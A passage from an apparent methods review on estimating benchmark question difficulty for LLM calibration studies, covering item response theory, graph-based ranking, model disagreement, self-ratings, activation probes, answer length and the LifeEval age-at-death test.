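*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) presents a more sensitive test using 114 models. The test adds a fourth parameter, a ceiling, which is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model gives the answer in the key. It fits each question twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once at 0, and flags the question if the second fit is better. GPT-5.4, combining the opinions of several strong models, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had a wrong key. This check is not fully independent of the test, because the test also relies on strong models disagreeing with the key.

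A reviewer should check each flagged question before it is deleted. Land and Bikel point out that the same pattern appears when weak models guess at random and strong models all choose a plausible wrong option. In that case the answer key is correct, and the strong models may be confidently wrong. Deleting such a question would remove real overconfidence from the study.

### Fitting the model step by step

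The first task is to choose models across the whole range of ability. If the abilities are known and the slope is 1, the standard error of a question's difficulty is approximately:

standard error = 1 / √(sum of P × (1 − P) over all answers)

The standard error of a question's estimated difficulty is 1 / √(the sum of P(1 − P) over all answers), where P is the chance that an answer is correct. If 12 models answer four times each and each answer has a 50% chance of being correct, the standard error is 1 / √(48 × 0.25), or 0.29 units. If all 12 models have abilities four units above the question's difficulty, that chance is 98% and the standard error is 1.1 units. Models that nearly always succeed therefore give a less precise estimate of difficulty, as olympiad medallists would on a school test.

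For benchmarks that do not require an AI agent, Sun and colleagues divided a public leaderboard into ten tiers by overall score and picked one model at random from each. They then added one more from the top and one from the bottom. The 12 models ranged from SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, to Qwen3.5, with 397 billion. For four agent benchmarks, they used published results for 15 to 66 proprietary models.

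The panel should not include the model whose calibration is under study, because its errors would affect which questions count as hard. It is best to leave out closely related models too, such as other versions of the same model.

Each panel model should answer each question several times, because its answers can vary from run to run. Sun and colleagues used 32 runs on mathematics contests with 30 or 40 questions, four or eight runs on larger benchmarks, and a single run on agent tasks. Repeated runs give a better estimate of how often a model succeeds, but they do not replace additional models, because a misreading peculiar to one model may recur in all 32 runs.

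Results are worth checking before fitting to make sure they contain enough information. Sun and colleagues computed 4 × p × (1 − p) for every question, where p is its solve rate, and required an average of at least 0.3. A question with a solve rate of 50% scores 1, and one at 95% scores 0.19. They applied the same test to the models. They also counted inversions, such as a model solving an easier question less often than a harder one, and allowed them in at most 30% of pairs. All 25 benchmarks passed, but a set of logic puzzles with five objects came close to the inversion limit, at 29%.

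*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers have to set both. For example, adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted chances unchanged. Land and Bikel pull the panel's average ability towards 0 and its standard deviation towards 1. A difficulty of 1.5 then means 1.5 standard deviations above that panel's average ability, and can only be interpreted relative to that panel.

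Sun and colleagues estimated the values with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that draws thousands of plausible sets of abilities and difficulties. They ran four separate chains of draws and checked three things:

- The chains should agree. A statistic called R-hat compares them and should be close to 1. Values above 1.05 are a common warning sign.
- The draws should contain enough independent information, because successive draws resemble each other. The effective sample size measures this.
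- There should be no "divergent transitions", which signal that the method may have missed some plausible values.

The one-parameter fits had R-hat values of at most 1.02 and no divergent transitions. When Sun and colleagues allowed two or three kinds of ability on 15 smaller benchmarks, R-hat exceeded 1.05 in 28 of 30 fits. Qu and colleagues report that mirt, a widely used IRT program, failed to converge on four of six large benchmarks.

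Refitting without some of the models shows how much the difficulty estimates depend on them. Sun and colleagues removed one of their 12 models at a time. The new estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals on every benchmark, and the lowest correlation in any single refit was 0.91. This is a fairly lenient test, since the two fits always share 11 models. Removing all of one developer's models is stricter, because it also removes closely related models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) did this with 122 models on 1,000 questions and found that difficulty stayed relatively stable.

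The last check uses models that were not in the panel. A researcher can estimate a new model's ability from half of the questions, predict its accuracy on the other half, and compare the prediction with its actual accuracy within bands of difficulty. If the model's estimated ability is 1, it should solve about 27 of 100 questions with difficulty 2. If it solves 45, which is four standard errors more than predicted, the scale does not describe the model well. A calibration trend along the scale would then be hard to interpret, because some questions labelled "hard" are not especially hard for the model.

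New questions don't require repeating the full fit. Sun and colleagues have the same models answer the new question, then estimate only its difficulty, keeping the models' estimated abilities fixed.

### Gaps and crowding along the scale

Once researchers have estimated the difficulty of each question, they can see which parts of the scale a benchmark covers. Sun and colleagues rescaled the difficulties in each benchmark so that the easiest question was at 0 and the hardest at 1. They then measured the largest gap between neighbouring questions and how far, on average, the questions would have to move to be evenly spread.

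| Benchmark | Questions | Largest gap | Five largest gaps together | Average distance from an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 (mathematics) | 40 | 0.217 | 0.539 | 0.089 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 30 | 0.179 | 0.502 | 0.077 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.165 | 0.423 | 0.148 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 0.058 | 0.175 | 0.164 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.045 | 0.175 | 0.178 |

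Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.10 between adjacent questions on the difficulty scale. Small benchmarks inevitably have larger gaps, but size alone does not explain the gaps in AIME 2024. Its 30 questions would be only 0.03 apart if they were evenly spaced, yet its five largest gaps cover half of the scale. HumanEval also has poor coverage, despite having more than a hundred questions.

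Sun and colleagues prove that a benchmark cannot reliably detect an improvement confined to a gap in its range of question difficulty, however many times the models answer its questions. The same reasoning applies to calibration. Suppose a model is 25 points overconfident on questions with difficulty between 0.60 and 0.75 and well calibrated everywhere else. If the benchmark has no questions in that range, the calibration trend looks flat, but the part of the line that crosses the gap is a guess.

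Ten of the benchmarks were on average at least 0.10 away from an even spread of difficulty, so their overall scores mostly reflect the difficulty levels where questions are concentrated. An overall calibration gap has the same weakness, since underconfidence on many easy questions can cancel strong overconfidence on a few hard ones. Reporting the gap and the number of questions for each band of difficulty shows where this happens.

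These figures depend on the rescaling. As in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, equal positions on two benchmarks do not mean equal difficulty, and one unusually hard question can stretch the scale and leave a gap between itself and the next hardest question. The size of the largest gap is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.017 to 0.041 depending on the benchmark.

To fill the gaps, Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing questions and used their panel to measure the difficulty of each new version. They kept the version whose difficulty was closest to the middle of the gap, subject to review by at least three human experts. Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. They also thinned out crowded regions by keeping the questions closest to evenly spaced points. On eight mathematics benchmarks, the average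 distance from an even spread fell from 0.096 to 0.028, but the thinning left a smaller sample.

### EIP, a graph-based alternative

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, estimate difficulty without a response curve. Their method, Empirical Interaction Propagation, resembles PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages by the links between them. Each model has a competence score and each question has a difficulty score:

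- A question's difficulty is the sum, over the models that failed it, of each model's competence divided by the number of questions that model failed.
- A model's competence is the sum, over the questions it solved, of each question's difficulty divided by the number of models that solved it.

The model scores and question scores depend on each other, so the method starts with equal scores and updates them in turn until they stop changing. At every step, it also gives each model and question a small equal share, which ensures that the scores converge to a single solution.

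Unlike the one-parameter model's estimate, EIP's difficulty estimate depends on which models failed a question. Suppose a strong model has a competence of 0.6 and failed 10 questions, while a weak one has a competence of 0.2 and failed 100. The strong model adds 0.06 to the difficulty of each question it failed, 30 times the 0.002 that the weak model adds. A drawback is that when the answer key is wrong, the strongest models will tend to "fail" the question, and EIP will rate it as very hard.

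Zhang and colleagues tested EIP on 30 models and 35,550 questions. They asked 20 people which question was harder in each of 70 pairs, and compared the majority view with each method's ranking.

| Method | Agreement with the majority | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| EIP | 90.0% | 0.006 seconds |
| Number of models that failed | 62.9% | not reported |
| IRT, one parameter | 50.0% | 30 minutes |
| IRT, two parameters | 51.4% | 63 minutes |
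| IRT, several abilities | 52.9% | 19 seconds |

Tossing a coin would give about 50% agreement on pairs of questions, so the IRT rankings appear worthless here. That result is suspicious because, when all models answer all questions, the one-parameter IRT model should rank questions exactly as the number of failures does, yet their agreement rates differ by 13 percentage points. A poor fit or a difference in how the comparison handled ties probably explains the gap, rather than a weakness of the IRT model itself. Qu and colleagues found that py-irt, another common program, was much less accurate than its competitors on simulated data. The comparison is good evidence that EIP is fast and matches human judgement on these pairs, but weak evidence that it beats a well-fitted IRT model.

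EIP also gives less information than IRT, because its scores rank the questions but don't give a chance of success. A researcher therefore can't use them to predict how a new model should do or to correct for guessing. EIP may be enough for sorting questions into a few bands, but a study that needs predicted accuracy still needs IRT.

### Limits set by the panel

Both methods place every question on a single scale, which may not suit every model. Suppose a model has ability 2 in mathematics and 0 in law, and a fit to both subjects together gives it an ability of 1. On questions of difficulty 1, the fit predicts 50% accuracy in both subjects, but the model gets 73% right in mathematics and 27% in law. If its confidence is 50% throughout, it will seem underconfident in mathematics and overconfident in law at the same nominal difficulty.

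Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that one dimension may be enough for language models, since they all learn mainly by predicting internet text. Qu and colleagues suspect that broad benchmarks involve several abilities. The failed fits with two or three abilities show that the data could not support a more complex model, but they do not show that the simple one is right. Fitting each subject separately is a practical safeguard if there are enough questions.

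Near-copies in the panel create false precision. IRT assumes that, once ability and difficulty are known, one model's success says nothing further about another's. Models that share training data or a developer often make the same mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates how many independent opinions a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Its panel of 21 model configurations judged product data. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reached a similar result, as its title indicates.

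These figures describe judges and do not carry over directly to models that answer questions. Models' errors correlate because the same questions tend to be hard for all of them, but IRT already accounts for this, so only the remaining correlation matters. Even a remaining correlation of 0.1 would make 12 models only as informative as 5.7 independent ones, and the true standard errors would be about 45% larger than the reported ones. Seven of Sun and colleagues' 12 models come from three developers. Land and Bikel excluded one model from any pair whose results had a correlation of 0.8 or more, but acknowledge that the rest were still not independent. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations to find flawed questions.

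The models' answers place no upper limit on the difficulty of a question that every model fails, or lower limit on one that every model solves. Bayesian methods still give an estimate, but it comes largely from the prior, the distribution of difficulties the researcher assumed beforehand. Suppose 12 models with ability 0 all fail a question four times each. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the most probable difficulty is 2.8. With a standard deviation of 2, it is 3.9. Under the same prior, every other question that these models fail all 48 times gets the same value, so the method can't rank them.

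Some researchers drop questions on which all models get the same result before fitting. Land and Bikel removed 8% of theirs because all the generative models gave the same answer, which in most cases was correct. Zhang and colleagues set aside only 2% because their panel of models was varied. When they used only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, over 30% of the questions looked impossible, and when they used only models above 50 billion, 58% looked too easy. A calibration study should keep the questions that all panel models fail and report them as a separate group at the hard end, without trusting their exact difficulties.

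Finally, the estimates become outdated. As models improve, they all solve questions that once separated them. New training data can also make some topics easier without changing others, which alters the order of difficulty. Truong and colleagues recommend adding new models every quarter. But if the panel's average ability rises by one unit and the new fit resets that average to 0, every question appears one unit easier. Keeping some old models in each new panel, with their abilities fixed at the earlier values, keeps results from different years on the same scale.

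## Using model disagreement, self-ratings and answer length

Solve rates and IRT both need an answer key, which open problems lack. Easier-to-obtain measures use signals that exist for any question, such as how much models disagree about the answer, how hard they rate the question, their internal activity as they process it, and how long their answers are. A model's confidence often depends on the same signals, so a careless choice of difficulty measure can itself produce a calibration trend.

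### Measuring disagreement

Within-model disagreement compares repeated samples from one model, and cross-model disagreement compares answers from several models. Repeated samples show how settled one model's answer is, while a panel can also expose errors peculiar to one model. The procedure is the same for both:

1. Collect the answers under identical conditions. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, took eight samples per question.
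2. On multiple-choice questions, shuffle the options between samples and record the content of the chosen option instead of its letter.
3. Group equivalent answers, such as "0.5" and "½".
4. Set unreadable answers aside and report how many there were.
5. Calculate the share of answers outside the largest group:

disagreement = 1 − (answers in the largest group / all answers)

An alternative is entropy, where p is the share of answers in each group:

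entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

If ten answers split 6–4, disagreement is 0.4 and entropy is 0.97 bits. If they split 6–1–1–1–1, disagreement is still 0.4 but entropy rises to 1.77 bits, because entropy also reflects how scattered the minority answers are. On a four-option question, disagreement cannot exceed 0.75 and entropy cannot exceed 2 bits. Both measures can go higher for written answers, so the two formats need separate scales.

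Shuffling the options matters because models favour some positions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reordered the options of 48 GPQA questions. The most common answer of GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI, 2025) kept the same content on only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for the larger GPT-4.1. Agreement measured in one fixed order therefore partly reflects a preference for certain letters.

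The word "entropy" can also refer to different measures. Althoubi found that entropy over the eight sampled answers predicted errors well, with an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88 for each of eight models. The entropy of the tokens within a single answer was much less reliable. For a single model, its AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 across benchmarks.

### Shared errors make hard questions look easy

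Disagreement is low whether the models in a panel agree on the right answer or on the same wrong one. On a two-option question, it is 0.1 if 90% of the panel answer correctly, 0.5 if half do, and 0.1 again if only 10% do. The same problem arises on questions with more options or written answers when the models that are wrong give the same answer.

Althoubi measured how often they do with a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers drawn from the same question match. If a question has n wrong answers, of which n_a give the particular answer a, then:

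collision index = Σ n_a × (n_a − 1) / (n × (n − 1))

Suppose a model answers questions E and F eight times each and gets each right twice. On E, five of the six wrong answers are 12 and one is 15, so the collision index is 20/30, or 0.67, and disagreement is 0.375. On F, two wrong answers appear twice each and two others appear once each, so the collision index is 4/30, or 0.13, and disagreement is 0.75. The model gets each question right 25% of the time, but E looks half as hard as F when difficulty is measured by disagreement.

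Reasoning makes such collisions more common. Althoubi used two Qwen3 models that can answer either directly or after writing out a chain of reasoning. Switching the reasoning on or off leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so differences in training cannot explain the results. The collision indices for the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, were:

| Benchmark | Answer format | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
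|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | written | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | written | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | written | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 options | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 10 options | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index also rose on all five benchmarks for the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. Several of the ten differences could individually be due to chance, and the large one on AMC is based on few questions, but all ten are increases. Because reasoning also raises accuracy, Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. One comparison had too few questions left, and the index rose in the other nine.

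Reasoning also reduced the share of hard questions, those on which fewer than half of the samples were correct, from 37% to 14% on average over the ten comparisons. But disagreement became a slightly worse indicator of the model's errors. For the smaller model, the AUROC of agreement on the four benchmarks other than MATH-500 was 0.87 with reasoning off and 0.81 with it on.

Ding's results show that a model can often give the same wrong answer across samples. Members of a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Some of the answer keys may be wrong, since Ding notes that a minority of the questions appear ambiguous or mislabelled.

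Disagreement between different models can also understate difficulty, because models often make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Suppose disagreement is the share of models that don't choose the most common answer. If 14 of 15 models fail a question and 12 of them choose the same option, disagreement is only 0.20. A question that ten models solve, while the other five split between wrong options, scores 0.33 and looks harder. Models from different developers also share errors. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got a GPQA question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases (71%), compared with the 38% expected from each model's letter preferences.

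Disagreement may be a less reliable measure of difficulty when the panel's models are stronger, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models coincide more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found correlated errors in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

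When models make the same errors, sorting questions by model disagreement can reverse a calibration trend. Suppose a study has 100 easy and 100 hard questions. On 40 of the hard ones, the tested model and the whole panel give the same wrong answer, and the tested model's confidence is 90%. Sorting by disagreement moves those 40 into the easy group because the models agree on them.

| Group | Questions | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration gap |
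|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Hard | 100 | 30% | 70% | +40 points |
| Low disagreement | 140 | 64% | 90% | +26 points |
| High disagreement | 60 | 50% | 57% | +7 points |

The model is overconfident only on hard questions, but the sorted data suggest that its overconfidence is mainly on easy ones.

### When confidence and difficulty are the same number

If nine of ten samples agree, confidence measured by agreement is 0.9 and difficulty measured by disagreement is 0.1. Because the two always add up to 1, a study that uses both will find with any model that confidence falls as questions get harder.

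The arithmetic limits the calibration gap but doesn't fully determine it, because the gap also depends on accuracy. Confidence of 0.3 can't exceed accuracy by more than 0.3, so the maximum overconfidence a study can record shrinks as disagreement grows. If accuracy is 60% where agreement is 0.9 and 40% where agreement is 0.5, the gap falls from +0.3 to +0.1, and calibration seems to improve on harder questions. The plot is a reliability diagram with its horizontal axis reversed.

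Taking confidence from one batch of samples and difficulty from another removes the chance errors that the two would share. The comparison is still circular, because both batches estimate how consistently the same model answers. Stated confidence is less closely tied to disagreement among the model's samples, but may still reflect the same uncertainty. Measuring disagreement among other models is safer, leaving out the tested model and its close relatives as in an IRT panel. Errors the models share can still distort the result, and so can ambiguity, since models may split between two defensible answers to an easy question.

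### Difficulty ratings by models

A model can rate a question's difficulty in a single call. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate microeconomics problems. In a separate call, each model rated the difficulty of every problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The correlation between a model's rating and its accuracy was only −0.185.

| Rating | Accuracy | Problems the model never solved |
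|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 14.2% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 42.3% |

The ratings pick out the hardest problems but barely separate the rest. A calibration study could use them to compare the quarter rated hardest with the others, but not to plot a trend across the whole range.

The ratings can also move in the wrong direction. Akimitsu made a second version of every problem by adding a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not change the answer. Accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points, yet the models rated the longer versions about 0.18 points easier on average. That drop could be chance (p = 0.07), but the ratings showed no sign of rising to match the lower accuracy.

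Self-ratings are also circular, though less so than disagreement. A model that mistakes a hard problem for a routine one may rate it as easy and answer it wrongly with high confidence, which puts the overconfident error in the easy group. Ratings from other models reduce this risk, unless those models misread the problem in the same way.

### Comparing questions in pairs

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons*, replaced ratings with comparisons. They showed OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro two problems and asked which was harder, with an instruction not to solve them. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each question a score b:

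chance that the model judges question i harder than question j = e^(b_i) / (e^(b_i) + e^(b_j))

The curve is the same as in one-parameter IRT, but here it describes a judgement about two questions, not the chance of solving either.

Comparing every pair among 1,876 algebra problems from Omni-MATH would have taken about 1.76 million comparisons. Ballon and colleagues used a smaller model to find how many were enough, and settled on 36 per question, or 33,768 in all. They then checked the scores against other measures of difficulty:

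| Compared with | Questions | Correlation, o3 | Correlation, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty labels | 1,876 algebra problems | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Human performance | 787 English reading questions | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Human performance | 34 problems from an Indian entrance exam | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| A model's errors | 1,876 algebra problems | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The scores correlate much better with the difficulty labels than with whether the model answered correctly. GPT-4o supplied some of the labels, for contests that AoPS had not covered, so part of this agreement is between two models. The correlation with errors is only 0.24, partly because the model answered about five in six problems correctly. With so few errors, even a perfect ranking would correlate at only about 0.67 if the scores were normally distributed, though 0.24 is still far below that. Comparisons seem to measure how hard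 a problem looks, much as an expert's rating does.

The method is attractive mainly because it can be used on problems nobody can solve. Ballon and colleagues could test it only on problems with known answers, so its accuracy on open problems is unknown. It resists random mistakes, since reversing 10% of the judgements lowered the correlation with the original scores by less than 6%. A systematic mistake, such as always judging the longer problem to be harder, would not average out. Showing each pair in both orders would at least cancel a preference for whichever problem comes first.

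### Reading difficulty from activations

As a model processes a question, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers that predicts some property of the question. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict the difficulty scores in *Easy2Hard-Bench*. They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer, and tested each probe on questions it had not been trained on.

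The best probes had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty on the AMC set and 0.81 on the Codeforces set, both of which use scores from human results. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems scored from other models' results, the best probe reached 0.58. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode human difficulty better than difficulty for models. But the datasets differ in their questions as well as in the source of their scores. AMC problems range from middle-school to high-school contests, and a probe may pick up obvious differences in topic and wording that GSM8K's more uniform problems lack.

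A probe can rate a new question without an answer key, but training it requires difficulty scores, and it inherits their faults. It also requires access to the model's activations, which is unavailable for most commercial models, and it may work poorly on kinds of questions it was not trained on. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) reports this last problem in a text classifier trained to predict expert difficulty levels. The classifier chose the exact level for 42–57% of problems from the benchmark it was trained on, but only 29–37% of those from another olympiad-level benchmark.

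### Reference answers, responses and reasoning

Studies use "answer length" to mean three different things. *Reference-answer length* is the length of the solution in the answer key. *Response length* is the length of everything the tested model writes. *Reasoning length* is the number of tokens a model generates before its final answer.

Reference-answer length is the same for every model, so it avoids the circularity, but unlike the other measures here it requires an answer key. It reflects how much work it takes to write a solution down rather than to find it. For example, the solution to the knockout-tournament puzzle takes one sentence, while a routine calculation can fill a page. Length also depends on the style of whoever wrote the answer, so a study should check on its own questions whether length tracks IRT difficulty.

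Evidence that response length reflects difficulty is mixed. Helzerman and colleagues gave six fairly small or older models problems from two olympiad-level benchmarks, HARP and Omni-MATH. Response length correlated moderately with expert difficulty on HARP and less on Omni-MATH. On 360 problems from the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates, the correlation was below 0.10. Those problems cover only three difficulty levels, which tends to lower any correlation, but human scores still correlated at 0.80 with the same levels. The models' accuracy hardly changed across the three levels, so what made the problems harder for people may not have made them harder for these models.

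Long reasoning is a fairly good sign of an error. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median incorrect chain of reasoning was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one on four benchmarks, though the lengths overlapped a lot. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) found that length was of little use before models were trained for reasoning, but afterwards it separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as stated confidence did.

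Althoubi disputes that the training is essential. On MATH-500, response length predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.87 for models that reasoned and 0.88 for models that did not. Althoubi attributes the difference between the two studies to question format. Length predicted errors well in mathematics with written answers (AUROC 0.76 to 0.97) and less well on multiple-choice questions (0.52 to 0.80).

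Answer length is a weaker signal in new domains. Outside MATH-500, its AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 for all eight of Althoubi's models. Two of the four other benchmarks were multiple-choice, so the change of format may explain part of the drop. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found that length barely predicted performance on a task that required models to infer causes from real texts, and that for most models the longer chains did slightly better.

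Even where length predicts errors, it may not measure question difficulty. Devic and colleagues report that length still predicted errors after they controlled for difficulty, so it must also reflect how a particular attempt is going. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) separated these two influences on a set of visual puzzles. Puzzles that took people longer also drew longer reasoning from the models, but the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. Among attempts at the same puzzle, models that failed had written more than models that succeeded, whereas people spent longer on their successful attempts.

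Sorting questions by the length of the tested model's own responses can therefore create a hard-easy effect even when the questions are equally hard. Suppose a model answers 100 equally hard questions with 50% confidence on each and gets 50 right. If 40 of its 50 errors fall in the longer half of its responses, accuracy is 20% in that half and 80% in the shorter half. The calibration gap (confidence minus accuracy) is then +30 points on the "hard" questions and −30 on the "easy" ones. Averaging the lengths of other models' responses instead avoids this direct link between the tested model's errors and the difficulty measure.

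A token limit cuts off the longest responses, often before they reach an answer, so a study should report the limit and how many responses hit it. Counts of words such as "maybe" and "wait" largely measure length. For one model, such a count had an AUROC of 0.81, which fell to 0.47 once Althoubi removed the effect of length. These words may also change confidence. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, found that phrases containing "wait" or "hmm" were among those that shifted the probability a model gave its answer.

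### When length also affects the scoring

Answer length can distort a study even if nobody uses it to measure difficulty, because multiplying token probabilities gives longer answers lower confidence. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 10-token answer gets a confidence of 0.60 and a 50-token answer gets 0.08.

Some scoring methods penalise length too. ROUGE-L, in its usual form, averages the share of the answer's words that match the reference and the share of the reference's words that match the answer. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1. "The capital of France is Paris" is also correct, but only one of its six words matches, so it scores 0.29 and counts as wrong under the common pass mark of 0.5. Its length also lowered its confidence, so the confidence signal appears to have detected an error even though the answer is correct.

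In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved that a bias shared by the confidence method and the scoring method systematically distorts AUROC. Random scoring errors only pull it towards 0.5. They tested eight confidence methods with seven scoring methods on four datasets and four models. Answer length alone, used as a confidence signal, did about as well as serious methods when answers were scored by word overlap or text similarity, but came last when a language model judged them. The model judges were the scoring methods least biased by length, and they agreed best with human markers on 450 answers.

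The same bias can distort a calibration trend. If the scoring method wrongly fails long answers, and harder questions get longer answers, measured accuracy falls too steeply and overconfidence seems to grow with difficulty. Santilli and colleagues recommend using a language model as judge, after checking it against human markers on the task being studied. Exact matching works for numbers and option letters, but Althoubi's grader marked a response wrong if it could not find one of the offered options in it, and those responses tended to be longer.

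## Setting difficulty by construction

The measures described so far estimate the difficulty of existing questions. A researcher can instead write questions that differ only in one feature that makes them harder. If a model's calibration gap is larger on the harder questions, that feature is probably the cause. Comparing existing question sets can't support that conclusion, because sets such as a law-school logic test and a school science quiz differ in subject, format and length as well as difficulty.

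In practice, changing one feature usually changes something else too.

### How LifeEval works

LifeEval, the age-at-death test by Michael and colleagues, comes close to the ideal. Its 808 questions vary the person's sex, the minimum age and the radius, which is the error permitted in the model's guess (1, 5, 10 or 20 years).

The score for a guess is the probability that it falls within the radius. Michael and colleagues calculate this from the US Social Security life tables for 2022, which list the chance that someone who reaches a given age dies at that age:

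chance of dying at age i = chance of surviving from the minimum age to i × death rate at age i

score = sum of these chances from (guess − radius) to (guess + radius)

Suppose a woman has reached 90, and the death rates at 90, 91 and 92 are 16%, 18% and 20% (invented figures). Her chance of dying at 90 is 0.16, at 91 it is 0.84 × 0.18 = 0.151, and at 92 it is 0.84 × 0.82 × 0.20 = 0.138. A guess of 91 with a radius of one year covers all three ages, so its chance of being correct is the sum, 0.449. A model that gives this guess 60% confidence is 15 points overconfident.

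Difficulty is 1 minus the best score any guess could achieve. If 91 is the best guess here, the difficulty is 0.55. Widening the radius adds more ages to the sum and makes the question easier, although it changes only one number in the question.

### Results on LifeEval

When the radius increased from one year to 20 years, the 11 models' average chance of success rose by 82 percentage points, from 9.6% to 92.0%, but their average confidence rose by only 46, from 34.2% to 80.5%.

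To compare models, the researchers plotted each model's overconfidence against difficulty and fitted a line. A slope of 0.5 on this line, called the hard-easy slope, means that overconfidence grows by 5 points for every 10 points of added difficulty. The models' guesses were nearly as good as possible, with average scores of 48% to 55% against a ceiling of 57%, so the slope mainly reflects how confidence changes with difficulty. A slope near 0 means that confidence falls about as fast as the chance of success, while a slope near 1 means that it hardly falls at all.

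| Model | Type | Hard-easy slope | Answers with strong signs of life-table recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 0.053 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 0.092 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | reasoning | 0.180 | 0.1% |
| o3 | reasoning | 0.189 | 50.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | reasoning | 0.327 | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | chat | 0.192 | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o | chat | 0.604 | 0.0% |
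| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | 0.782 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | chat | 0.874 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | chat | 0.941 | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | chat | 0.996 | 0.0% |

The average slope was 0.168 for reasoning models and 0.732 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3's confidence barely changed with difficulty. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for the others, so the reasoning models' confidence also better distinguished likely successes from unlikely ones.

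### Results on ordinary question sets

The same models also took five existing tests. The figures below are averages over all 11.

| Question set | Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (school science) | 995 | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 173 | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12 points |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 2,503 | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10 points |
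| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 86 | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25 points |
| HaluEval (judging a supplied answer) | 1,790 | 52.1% | 68.9% | +17 points |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and most overconfident on the logic puzzles, which looks like a hard-easy effect. But difficulty does not explain everything, since the models were more underconfident on SAT-EN than on SciQ, although SAT-EN was slightly harder. HaluEval's 52.1% is the share of supplied answers that were correct, so it does not measure difficulty.

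The average for the logic puzzles also combines two very different groups of models. Four models solved at least 95% of the puzzles, and their gaps ranged from −15 to +4 points. The other seven solved 29% to 45% and were 26 to 55 points overconfident. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form. This cut the set from 230 puzzles to 86, and the remaining puzzles may not be typical.

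### Chance is a special kind of difficulty

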